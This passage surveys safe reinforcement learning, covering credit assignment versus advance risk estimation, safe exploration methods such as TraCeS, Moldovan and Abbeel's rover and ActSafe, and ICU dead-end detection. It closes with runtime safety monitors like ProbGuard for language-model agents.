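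When results are random, even the action's own outcome provides little evidence of its risk. If the brakes fail 1 percent of the time, the car at (6, 4) has a 3.9 percent risk of crashing, and a driver learns almost nothing about that risk by surviving once. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a risk is below 1 percent takes about 300 trials without a crash. At a risk of 3.9 percent, the car would crash about 12 times in 300 trials.

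Past violations can still help prevent later ones. A manufacturer can use one car's crash to protect all its other cars, as long as they behave the same way as the one that crashed. The need to assign risk before acting is strictest for the first car, or for a kind of accident that has never happened.

### Four differences

| | Credit assignment | Estimating risk in advance |
|---|---|---|
| When is the answer needed? | After the outcome, in time for a later attempt | Before the action |
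| What does it measure? | How much an action contributed to a total of rewards or costs | The worst event still ahead, or its probability |
| Which future does it assume? | What the agent actually did next | The safest behaviour still available |
| What does an error cost? | Slower learning, which later data can correct | A violation, or the loss of a harmless action |

There is far more time to assign credit than to assign risk. A learner can store trajectories and go through them repeatedly overnight, but a safety filter may have only a few milliseconds before the car has to act, so most of the work of assessing risk has to be done in advance.

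In the braking example, the safety value shows that accelerating was the mistake, which the traces obscured. The value is −6 at (9, 3), and accelerating raises it to 1, where it stays during all three braking steps. The entire increase of 7 therefore comes from accelerating, and none from braking. Keeping speed at (9, 3) would have raised the value by 3, and braking there would have left it unchanged. We can therefore use an exact safety value to explain an accident afterwards as well as to warn of it beforehand.

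The assumed future matters when the agent makes its mistake late. Suppose the driver accelerates from (7, 2) to (4, 3), accelerates again to (0, 4) and crashes. A learner that rates actions by what actually happened lowers its rating of both. But the car could still have stopped after the first, so only the second made the crash unavoidable. Some credit assignment methods can correct for this, such as Q-learning, which updates each action as if the agent would choose the best-rated action from then on. But Q-learning gets its ratings from data, so if no recorded driver braked at (4, 3), it has no data on what braking there would have achieved.

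Errors in credit assignment usually shrink as the agent collects more trajectories, but a risk estimate that is too low can cause an accident before the agent can correct it. An estimate that is too high does less immediate damage but may never improve. For example, if a filter wrongly rejects keeping speed at (9, 3), the car never reaches (6, 3) that way and never collects the data that would show the filter was wrong.

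### Eleven crashes to learn about one state

The braking example shows how many crashes a learner may need. Suppose the learner starts without knowing how the car moves, stores a separate result for every action in every state, and treats each action as possibly safe until it has tried that action. To learn that (5, 4) is irrecoverable, it has to rule out every way of continuing from there.

| State | Brake | Keep speed | Accelerate | Crashes |
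|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | (2, 3) | (1, 4) | (0, 5) | 0 |
| (2, 3) | (0, 2) | crash | crash | 2 |
| (1, 4) | crash | crash | crash | 3 |
| (0, 5) | crash | crash | crash | 3 |
| (0, 2) | crash | crash | crash | 3 |

The total is 11, and since a crash ends the trajectory, the learner has to wreck the car 11 times. It can't skip any of these actions, because an untried action might be the one that avoids the wall.

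The number of crashes the learner needs rises with speed. For states one cell short of the stopping distance, it is 3 at speed 2, 5 at speed 3, 11 at speed 4, 19 at speed 5 and 35 at speed 6. These figures assume that every action always has the same result. With unreliable brakes, the learner would have to repeat each test many times.

Backward induction reaches the same conclusion with no crashes because it starts from the known dynamics. A learner that knows only that constant braking is always the safest choice needs just one crash, because braking from (5, 4) fails and so every other choice must fail too. A neural network may also need fewer than 11 crashes because it generalises from one state to similar ones, but without such knowledge it may generalise wrongly.

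### The same update with different data

A sceptic could reply that risk assignment and credit assignment differ only in name. A safety critic uses temporal-difference updates to pass the cost of each violation back to earlier actions, which is credit assignment with costs in place of rewards. The agent then uses the resulting estimates before acting, just as any agent uses its value estimates.

The objection is right about the update, but the update doesn't determine whether the data come from the agent's own past crashes, simulator transitions or other machines' records. Nor does it determine whether the estimate is ready before the agent's first dangerous action. For the thousandth car in a fleet, an advance estimate may consist entirely of credit assigned to the crashes of the other 999. The first car has no such record, so its estimate must come from another source.

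Moazami and Doerschuk (2020), in *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning*, combine credit assignment with assigning risk before acting in an algorithm called Survive. After each failure, the agent labels the last few states before it as dangerous. The label is 1 at the failure and shrinks by a constant factor with each step further back. A neural network learns these labels, along with labels of 0 for random states from earlier in the episode. Before acting, the agent predicts the next state for each possible action and chooses the action with the lowest predicted danger.

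With a factor of 0.9, one crash gives labels of 0.90 to (0, 2), 0.81 to (2, 3) and 0.73 to (5, 4). On its next visit to (9, 3), the agent would predict that accelerating leads to (5, 4) and choose a different action. If the designer extends the labels back one more step, (9, 3) gets 0.66 even though it is recoverable, because the labels depend only on how many steps before the crash a state occurred.

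Moazami and Doerschuk assume that all actions are safe until experience shows otherwise, so the agent has to fail before it has any labels. They tested Survive only on CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, so a fallen pole did no damage. The agent learned in far fewer steps than standard model-free methods.

Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, learn how often each action in each state has appeared in a trajectory that ended in a violation. Let $y=1$ mean that a trajectory is unsafe. By Bayes' theorem, the risk is

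$$p(y=1\mid s,a)=\frac{p(s,a\mid y=1)\,p(y=1)}{p(s,a)}$$

Suppose 10 percent of trajectories are unsafe, and an action makes up 0.4 percent of the steps in those trajectories but only 0.1 percent of all steps. Its risk is $0.004\times0.1/0.001$, or 40 percent. A network learns to distinguish steps in unsafe trajectories from steps in general, and its output gives the ratio of the two frequencies. The method doesn't need examples known to be safe, which would be hard to identify because a harmless-looking action may lead to a violation much later.

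The agent ends a trajectory early if the risk exceeds a threshold, and it also subtracts a penalty for risk from its reward. On four simulated robots, it did about as well as SMBPO, the look-ahead method of Thomas and colleagues, without learning a model of the dynamics. Zhang and Guo accept that an agent in an unknown environment will "inevitably encounter unsafe states" at first.

They calculate how early a trajectory will stop by assuming that risk rises at a constant rate until the violation. For a trajectory of 100 steps that starts with a risk of 10 percent, a threshold of 50 percent would stop it after 44 steps. The braking car's risk under the safest policy instead jumps from 0 to 100 percent with one action and stays there, so a warning that appears halfway to the crash may come too late.

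### Dead-ends in intensive care

Hospital records include many deaths, so researchers can study fatal outcomes without experimenting on new patients. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) used such records to identify treatments to avoid. They define a medical dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatments follow. They didn't try to find the best treatment, because doctors can't ethically try every alternative and the records therefore contain too little evidence of what each would achieve.

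Their method, Dead-end Discovery, gives a reward of −1 for a death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. The value $Q_D^*(s,a)$ of a treatment is then minus the lowest probability of death achievable after it. Three risks add up to that probability: the treatment may kill the patient immediately, it may lead to a dead-end, or a patient who could have survived may die by chance despite the best later treatment. The method confirms its warnings with a second value, $Q_R^*$, which is based on a reward of 1 for recovery.

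Fatemi and colleagues use the first value to limit how often a policy may choose each treatment, a condition they call treatment security:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\le 1+Q_D^*(s,a)$$

If a treatment carries at least an 80 percent risk of death, the policy may choose it at most 20 percent of the time. For the braking car, the limit for accelerating at (9, 3) is zero. The rule is weak against smaller risks. It lets the policy choose a treatment with a 5 percent risk of death up to 95 percent of the time, even if another treatment has no risk. In a dead-end every limit is zero, so no policy can satisfy the rule.

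The data came from 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. Each step covers four hours and includes 44 measurements. The 25 possible treatments combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One neural network summarises the patient's history, and two others estimate the values for death and recovery. Fatemi and colleagues trained the networks on three quarters of the patients and tested them on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died.

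A red flag appears when a patient's estimates fall below set thresholds. At 24 hours before death, the method flagged more than 12 percent of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6 percent. At 48 hours, it classed 2.7 percent of those patients as already in a dead-end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2 percent. If the 48-hour rates applied to the whole test group, the method would flag about 8 patients who died and 5 who survived. Many of the flags would be false despite the low error rate because far more patients survived than died.

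Red flags that lasted longer better distinguished patients who died from survivors. About a third of the patients who died stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5 percent of survivors. Among 74 patients who died and 77 survivors, the estimates began to fall sharply four to eight hours before the first flag. The treatments that doctors gave also scored worse than the five the method rated safest.

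A red flag doesn't establish that death was unavoidable. In theory, every treatment in a dead-end has a value of −1, but the red threshold was −0.25. The method compared this threshold with the median treatment value because estimates for rarely used treatments can be very inaccurate. Half of the treatments could therefore still offer the patient a better chance. We also can't tell from the records whether a patient who died would have survived with a different treatment. Doctors may choose stronger drugs because a patient is already getting worse, which would make the drugs look more dangerous than they are.

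Fatemi and colleagues did not test the method at another hospital or ask doctors to review its advice. They say the flags should alert doctors but never alone determine who receives treatment. Within those limits, the study supports the answer to the sceptic. The networks learned by credit assignment from patients whose outcomes were known, and the hospital could use their estimates before treating someone else.

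### Blame from labels on whole trajectories

Records are harder to use if people know that something went wrong but not when it happened. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) train an agent from labels that mark a trajectory, or its first part, as acceptable or unacceptable. The agent never sees the cost of a step or the limit on the total cost. They assume violations are irreversible, so a trajectory that becomes unacceptable stays that way.

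TraCeS extends the earlier work of Low and Kumar, in which a recurrent network multiplied a probability for each step to judge the whole trajectory. The number for step $t$ is now the ratio between two successive estimates:

$$\hat P_t^{\Delta}=\frac{\hat P(\text{no violation by step } t)}{\hat P(\text{no violation by step } t-1)}$$

If the estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the ratio is 0.5. The agent converts this ratio to a cost of $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69, and gives the costs to a standard algorithm with an expected-cost limit. To make at least 90 percent of trajectories acceptable, the average total cost must not exceed $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105.

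This limit is stricter than the original requirement. Suppose 95 out of 100 trajectories are certain to be acceptable and the other five each have a 1 percent chance of being acceptable. On average, about 95 percent are acceptable, which is more than enough to meet the original requirement. But each of the five has a cost of 4.6, so the average cost is 0.23 and the algorithm rejects the policy.

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks, where an episode was acceptable if its total cost stayed within 25. On the eight tasks in the main comparison, TraCeS had an average cost between 11 and 24. A simpler method that also had to learn both the cost and the limit exceeded 25 on five of them. On the half-cheetah, TraCeS had an average cost of 22 after 2,749 labelled trajectories, while the simpler method had a cost of 100 after 6,000. On one task, TraCeS averaged 24.1 with a standard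 deviation of 3.9 between training runs, so some runs probably exceeded the limit.

The labels came from the simulators' true costs. Each covered only 5 or 20 steps, which narrowed down when a violation had occurred. The network was also first trained on recorded data. In a small additional test, a person labelled 100 trajectories per training run by whether the half-cheetah fell within 150 steps. TraCeS avoided falls more often than the two methods it was compared with.

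The costs that TraCeS assigns tend to peak near the step where the total crosses the limit. Even if every violation adds one unit to the total, TraCeS tends to assign more cost to the last ones. Low and colleagues therefore describe the assigned costs as a useful substitute for the true cost and don't claim to recover it.

For the braking car, blame that peaked at the violation would come too late. If every step were labelled, the trajectory would still be acceptable at (5, 4), (2, 3) and (0, 2). A perfect estimator would give ratios of 1 for accelerating and for the first two braking steps, and 0 for the last, so all the blame would fall on braking at (0, 2). TraCeS therefore also trains a critic to predict later costs, which must trace those costs back to the acceleration at (9, 3). With labels only at the end of each trajectory, the network might assign blame to the acceleration directly,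 since it would occur more often in rejected trajectories than in accepted ones. Either way, the training data must include trajectories that people or a simulator have already rejected.

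## Where an advance estimate of risk can come from

An agent can estimate the risk of an untried action only if it knows something that connects the action to what it has already observed. Suppose the braking car is parked against the wall at (0, 0) and has two identical, unlabelled pedals. The brake does nothing to a parked car, and the accelerator drives it into the wall. An agent that tries both pedals will crash. Before it presses either, nothing it has observed distinguishes them, so it can guarantee its survival only by pressing neither, and then it never learns which one is the accelerator.

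If the car starts 100 cells from the wall instead, the learner can try both pedals safely. But what it learns is useful near the wall only if the pedals work the same way there, and tests far from the wall can't prove that. The methods below all rely on assumptions of this kind, of varying strength.

### Why thorough exploration is fatal

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a general version of this limit in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their environments never restart and may follow any rules that a computer could simulate, including rules that change over time. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected return approaches the best achievable from its current position. Even an agent stuck in a trap meets this modest standard, because nothing better is achievable from there.

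The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings near-maximal rewards forever. Then, for any event, the probability is 1 that the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some situation keeps recurring from which a fixed course of action would cause the event with at least some probability $\varepsilon$. When the event is the agent's destruction, the proof runs as follows:

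1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only a limited number of times, although it keeps getting the chance.
2. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has seen, but gives maximal rewards forever after one more attempt.
3. Real rewards stay below the maximum, so an agent that never makes that attempt falls short of the optimum in this other environment. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore make it, and the same argument applies after every later attempt.
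4. If destruction stays accessible, each attempt at the fatal course destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$. The chance of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which falls to zero.

The agent avoids destruction only if it becomes unable to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They argue that a person or an autopilot in that condition would have lost most other abilities too.

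The proof requires the agent to do well in every computable environment. Designers can avoid its conclusion if they can rule out some environments or accept less than the optimum. A Bayesian agent, which weighs possible environments by their probability, may settle for less than the optimum even if its designers don't intend it to. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always earns 0.5. Another earns 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50 percent chance that it never earns anything. At first, trying the second action raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and earns nothing, the chance that it will ever earn anything falls to 1 in 103, and trying again is worth at most 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the first action. The agent then stops exploring and may miss a permanent reward of 1.

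Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that this probability falls to zero and that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They tested it on a small grid where each cell had a 20 percent chance of holding a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7 percent of steps and earned more reward than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. But the mentor protects Mentee only during exploration, and Mentee can still enter a trap when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs.

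### Exploring only where return remains likely

A Mars rover can't rely on a mentor for timely guidance, because it could drive about 20 metres before new instructions arrive from Earth. The method in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) lets such an agent explore only where it can probably return to its starting point.

The agent starts with a belief $\beta$, which assigns probabilities to the possible dynamics $P$. It explores with a policy $\pi_o$ until someone recalls it at a random time $T$, then follows a return policy $\pi_r$ to its starting state $s_0$. The exploration policy is acceptable if

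$$\max_{\pi_r}\ \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\beta}\Big[\Pr\big(\text{return to } s_0 \mid \pi_o \text{ until } T,\ \text{then } \pi_r\big)\Big]\ \ge\ \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the probability of return that the designer requires. A single return policy has to work across the possible dynamics, because the agent doesn't know which of them is true. Suppose the way home leads either up or left, with equal probability, and the wrong choice is fatal. A way home certainly exists, but the agent has only a 50 percent chance of taking it.

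Planning with the average dynamics hides this kind of uncertainty. Suppose the only way home is a slope that the rover can either always climb or never climb, with an 80 percent chance that it can. In the average model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to get home. In reality, it has a 20 percent chance of being stuck forever.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any acceptable policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every such problem in a reasonable time as the problems grow. Their proof translates a logic puzzle into a route home for the agent. The puzzle is to decide whether a set of statements can each be made true or false so that every condition on a list is met. Each step of the route is passable only if a certain statement is true, so finding out whether the agent could ever return is as hard as solving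 the puzzle.

They therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. It uses the average dynamics but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from every step:

$$\sigma(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\min\left(0,\ P(s'\mid s,a)-\bar p(s'\mid s,a)\right)\big]$$

where $\bar p$ is the average transition probability. For the slope, the penalty is 0.32 per attempt. The average model predicts 1.25 attempts, so the total penalty is 0.4 and the estimated probability of return is 60 percent. The true figure is 80 percent, so the estimate errs on the safe side. The algorithm first finds the best return policy under this estimate, then the most informative exploration policy that keeps the estimate above $\delta$.

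The first experiments used grids in which each cell had a height from 1 to 5. The agent could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it saw the heights of neighbouring cells. A standard explorer soon dropped into places it couldn't leave. The safe explorer uncovered a larger share of randomly generated grids, even though it had fewer actions to choose from.

The Mars experiment simulated 15,000 steps in a real area measuring 2 by 1 kilometres. Satellite measurements supplied the initial belief about the terrain. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. Information gained is the reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the map.

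| Required probability of return | Information gained | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

The rover without a safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the average dynamics without the penalty did just as badly, even with a required probability of 98 percent. The test covers only one area, and Moldovan and Abbeel didn't report how often the cautious rovers got stuck.

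### Assuming that similar states have similar risks

Unlike the rover, which could see the ground ahead, some agents can't see a danger in advance. They can still infer risk from nearby measurements if the risk changes smoothly. Suppose a server hall must not exceed 25 degrees. The hall is at 20 degrees under a load of 10 units, and the designer knows that each extra unit adds at most 2 degrees. The agent can then safely raise the load to 12.5 units. If it measures 22 degrees at that load, it can safely raise the load to 14 units.

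Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause applied this principle to Markov decision processes in 2016. Their agent starts from a set of states known to be safe and uses a Gaussian process to estimate the safety of neighbouring states. It enters a new state only if the pessimistic end of the estimate is safe and it can return to the known safe set. Without the second condition, the agent could enter a hollow that looks safe and be unable to get out.

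In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the approach to continuous systems and defined safety as stability, meaning that the controller must be able to bring the system back to a resting point. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method assumes access to a simulator that can generate transitions on demand, so it doesn't suit an agent that can learn only by acting. Related methods that enlarge a safe set of policies have worked on real machines, but only for simple controllers with a few adjustable parameters.

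These guarantees depend on the smoothness assumption. If a cooling unit cuts out at 13 units of load and the temperature jumps by 5 degrees, the agent breaks the limit at 14 units even though it followed the rule exactly. The safe set also can't expand past unsafe loads. If loads just below 20 units are unsafe, but a second cooler starts at 20 and makes higher loads safe again, the agent never discovers those higher safe loads.

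### Bayesian risk over the next few steps

An agent with sensors may know which nearby states are unsafe without knowing how its own actions move it. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) estimate risk for such an agent. The agent counts how often each action has led to each next state, and its prior works like a set of imaginary earlier observations. For example, if the prior contains 12 moves in the intended direction and one in each of four other directions, the agent initially estimates the probability of each wrong move as 1/16.

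The agent gives a risk of 1 to every unsafe state it can see and passes this risk back for $m$ steps. The calculation is the earlier one for the lowest achievable probability of a violation, but with estimated transition probabilities $\bar p$:

$$\bar\rho^{\,n+1}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\bar p(s'\mid s,a)\,\bar\rho^{\,n}(s'),\qquad \bar\rho^{\,n}(s)=\min_a\bar\rho^{\,n}(s,a)$$

Permitted states start with a risk of 0. The horizon $m$ can't exceed the range of the sensors, so a short range leaves the same gap as any short look-ahead.

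Two actions may have the same expected risk although the agent has tried one a thousand times and the other once. The agent therefore also estimates the variance $\bar V$ of its belief about the risk. Cantelli's inequality limits how likely a random quantity is to exceed its mean by a given amount, and it yields a level that the risk stays below with confidence $C$:

$$\Phi=\bar\rho^{\,m}(s,a)+\sqrt{\frac{\bar V\,C}{1-C}}$$

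Suppose the expected risk is 5 percent, its standard deviation is 4 percentage points and the designer accepts a risk of up to 10 percent. At 90 percent confidence, $\Phi$ is 17 percent and the agent rejects the action. At 50 percent confidence, $\Phi$ is 9 percent and the agent may take it. The algorithm lowers the confidence level $C$ as the agent visits a state more often, so eventually the agent judges actions there by expected risk alone. If every action exceeds the limit, the agent takes the one with the lowest expected risk.

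The bound is approximate because the mean and variance are approximations. Mitta and colleagues prove that the estimated risk converges to the true risk if the agent visits every reachable state and action infinitely often. A cautious agent deliberately avoids doing this, so the theorem gives little assurance that the agent's risk estimates are accurate for the actions it rejects.

The test environment is BridgeCross, a grid where the agent has to cross a narrow bridge between unsafe cells. The agent moves as intended 96 percent of the time and otherwise slips in a random direction. The figures are averages over ten agents. The remaining episodes ran out of time.

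| Prior | Accepted risk | Episodes | Crossings | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 33% | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| Uninformative | 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Weak | 33% | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 |
| Weak | 1% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Accurate | 1% | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| Q-learning with a penalty | no limit | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

With the uninformative prior, lowering the accepted risk to 1 percent made the agent less safe. When the agent first saw an unsafe cell nearby, it judged every action too risky and picked one at random. If that action did no harm, the agent then rated it the safest and repeated it on every visit. One agent kept choosing to stay beside the unsafe cell until it slipped.

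At an accepted risk of 1 percent, the accurate prior led to more failures than the weak one. The weak prior put the chance of slipping in any given direction at 6.25 percent instead of the true 1 percent, which kept the agent one cell further from danger. The agent with the accurate prior walked beside unsafe cells because it correctly judged that each step there was within the limit, but those small risks added up over many episodes. When Mitta and colleagues lowered the limit to 0.33 percent, the accurate prior gave the fastest learning of all the settings and only about one failure per agent.

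In a version of Pacman with about 4,000 states, an agent with a two-step horizon failed 77 times before its overall success rate passed 75 percent. With a three-step horizon it failed 68 times, while Q-learning failed in all 1,500 of its episodes. The comparison used only one run per horizon. As Mitta and colleagues acknowledge, the longer horizon also raises every risk estimate, so a lower risk limit might have had the same effect as looking further ahead.

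### Learning to stay safe in a simulator first

Besides those priors about individual actions, a designer can give the agent a complete skill, such as keeping its balance, before it explores. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) compares such an agent to hikers, who can walk on unfamiliar paths because they already know how not to fall.

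Their agent first learns a safety policy in a simulator, where it can start from any state. It then explores with a new policy that tries to reach various goals, and the safety policy takes over when the risk becomes too high. The safety policy serves the same purpose as the backup policy that Hans and colleagues used for their turbine. Because the safety policy doesn't depend on the goals, it should work wherever the machine's dynamics are the same.

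The agent uses two safety critics to decide when to switch policies. One estimates how many steps the safety policy needs to return to a comfortable state, and the other estimates the worst constraint value on the way. Both predict a range of outcomes, and the agent uses the average of the worst 10 percent.

The tests used a cart that balances a pole while moving to a target position, and a simulated drone. Doing nothing leads to failure in both. The cart made at most 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps of exploration and the drone at most 7 in a million, and some runs had none. A standard learner made far more. The drone reached almost as many goals as it did with the standard learner. The cart reached about 70 percent of its goals, compared with 98 percent for the standard learner, partly because some targets were close to the edge of its track.

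All the cart's mistakes happened while the safety policy was in control, so the switch had come too late. Before a typical mistake, the critics' estimates differed widely, a sign that pretraining had rarely covered that situation. The number of mistakes depended heavily on the quality of pretraining. Exploration with one pretrained policy caused no mistakes in three runs, while the worst policy led to more than 25. Both phases used the same simulated machines, so the tests don't show how well the method works on a real machine that differs from its simulator.

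### Learned models with uncertainty estimates

Without a simulator, an agent can learn a model as it explores and avoid plans about which the model is uncertain. ActSafe (As et al.) applies this idea to whole policies, judging each by its highest cost under any model that fits the data. It requires smooth dynamics, a model with reliable uncertainty estimates, and at least one policy already known to be safe.

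ActSafe adds a new policy to its safe set if the worst-case cost of a policy already in the set, plus a measure of the difference between the two, does not exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and the old policy has a worst-case cost of 15. A new policy that differs by 8 is acceptable, but one that differs by 12 is not. If more data reduce the old policy's worst-case cost to 11, the policy that differs by 12 becomes acceptable too. ActSafe therefore begins by running the safe policies the model is least certain about, and starts to maximise reward only when the safe set is large enough.

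As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected total cost stays within the limit in every episode. Because this guarantee covers only the average, an individual trajectory can still exceed the limit. The theorem also guarantees that, after a finite number of episodes, the method finds a policy that is nearly optimal among those the safe set can grow to include. Doubling the episode length multiplies the bound on the number of episodes by at least 64. For robots with cameras, As and colleagues use a practical variant and report significantly fewer violations than with other methods.

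Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, ask for less at the start. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, needs a definition of failure and some initial data from the environment. It repeats three steps:

1. Train a model that also estimates its own uncertainty.
2. Train a safety filter on trajectories simulated in the model, treating entry into an uncertain region like a failure.
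3. Train the task policy with the filter in place, and add the new data to the old.

With more data, the uncertain region shrinks and the filter permits more actions. UPSi, the earlier filter by Frauenknecht and colleagues, searches for a plan that ends in a terminal safe set. Dyna-SAuR instead learns in advance a boundary between permitted and forbidden actions. For a car whose actions run from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration), the filter might permit only values of −0.5 or below, which forces the car to brake at half strength or more. Training penalises the filter for being stricter than necessary.

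Eisele and colleagues report at least 100 times fewer failures during training than with leading methods, with equal or better performance. They tested the filter on a cart with a pole and a simulated walking robot. The filter is designed to keep the agent safe with high probability over a limited horizon, because random disturbances of unlimited size rule out a permanent guarantee. It also needs initial data, which someone has to collect safely without it.

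### The cost of caution

A count of violations means little without a measure of what the agent achieved. The table compares stricter and looser settings of two methods. The BridgeCross rows come from a version with nine actions instead of five and use the weak prior. For the cart, each setting is a pair of thresholds on the predicted number of steps to a comfortable state. The safety policy takes over at the first threshold and hands back control at the second.

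| Task | Setting | Failures while learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeCross | 1% accepted risk | 14.5 in 500 episodes | 17.6 crossings |
| BridgeCross | 33% accepted risk | 38.9 in 500 episodes | 444.7 crossings |
| Cart with pole | 30 / 30 steps | none in any run | very few goals reached |
| Cart with pole | 70 / 30 steps | 0 to 27 per run | about 70% of goals reached |

On the bridge, the stricter limit prevented about 24 failures per agent but reduced crossings by more than 400. The best setting may also differ between machines. A gap between the two thresholds gave the best compromise for the cart, but the drone was safest when the thresholds were equal.

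When a failure ends the trajectory, some caution can help an agent explore more, because avoiding failure leaves more time to explore. The rover without a safety requirement learned less than any of the cautious rovers, and Q-learning hardly ever crossed the bridge in its first 500 episodes because it kept failing on the way. Caution becomes a disadvantage once it excludes actions that the agent would have survived.

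The published results can't be used to rank the methods, because they come from different tasks and few of the papers measure both failures and the share of the safe region that the agent reached. ActSafe's theorem compares its policy only with others that the growing safe set can reach, so it doesn't show how much safe behaviour lies beyond that set.

An agent can correct a wrong prior only where it can test that prior. An optimistic error can stay hidden until it causes an accident. Suppose the braking car tests its brakes a hundred times on dry road and concludes that it can stop from (6, 4). If the last six cells are icy, the car crashes even though every test was accurate. More tests on dry road would only make the learner more confident. To avoid the crash, it would need either other evidence, such as a thermometer reading or a report from another driver, or enough distance to stop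 even on ice.

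## Trajectories of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model operates software. The model receives a task in ordinary language. It calls a tool, such as one that reads a file or sends an email, and uses the result to choose the next call. The agent's trajectory is the sequence of these calls and results. Nobody has equations for how such an agent and its surroundings behave, so researchers estimate its risk from recorded runs or simulators.

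### The conversation and the outside world

The agent's state consists of the conversation so far and the condition of everything the agent can change, such as files, accounts and permissions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates these two parts because a developer can always cut the conversation back to an earlier point, but can only partly reverse the agent's effects on the outside world. For example, removing the record of an email from the conversation doesn't unsend the email. The forbidden states are therefore states of the outside world in which the agent has lost data, leaked a secret or spent money it shouldn't have.

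Suppose an agent has to free some disk space and then update a customer list.

| Step | Action | Backup | Original | Old list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | delete the backup | gone | intact | safe in the original |
| 2 | overwrite the original | gone | replaced | lost |

Suppose an agent deletes a file's backup and then overwrites the original. Either command alone is harmless because the other copy remains, but together they destroy the data. A check that evaluates each command separately allows both. To block the overwrite, the check needs a variable that records whether a backup still exists.

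After step 1 the agent can still protect the list by making a new copy or by leaving the original alone. The state would be irrecoverable if a job were scheduled to overwrite the original at midnight and the agent could neither cancel it nor copy the file.

The order of steps can also make a valid action harmful. *Agents as Software* (2026) gives the example of a refund with a correct order number and amount, which the agent should not be able to issue until it has confirmed that the customer returned the goods. The paper proposes analysing an agent's possible paths before it runs and flagging any that reach the refund without this confirmation.

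### Estimating risk from earlier runs

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor first released as Pro2Guard. It estimates the probability that an agent will stay safe from its current state onwards. One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method has four steps:

1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state.
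2. The designers record runs of the agent and count how often each state follows each other state.
3. The counts become the transition probabilities of a Markov chain, from which a program calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe state.
4. During a run, the monitor looks up this probability for the current state and intervenes if it is below a threshold.

To avoid treating unseen events as impossible, the household version adds one imaginary observation of every transition that the expert considers possible:

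$$\hat p(s'\mid s)=\frac{n(s,s')+1}{n(s)+k(s)}$$

Here $n(s,s')$ is the number of observed transitions from $s$ to $s'$, $n(s)$ is the number of all observed transitions from $s$, and $k(s)$ is the number of possible next states. If the agent has left a state 20 times and four next states are possible, a next state that never occurred gets a probability of 1/24, about 4 percent.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini model, using 30 recorded runs per task.

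| Response to a low estimate | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| no monitor | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop the run | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop the run | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop the run | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stop the run | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn the model and let it revise | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

With the strictest stopping rule, at least 87 percent of runs ended with neither a violation nor a completed task. A warning kept most of the completed tasks but allowed five times as many unsafe runs.

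The same method monitored a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. It gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios, although at a threshold of 0.3 one warning came only 0.01 seconds ahead. The false-alarm rate on safe drives was zero at that threshold, 75 percent at 0.5, and 100 percent at 0.7.

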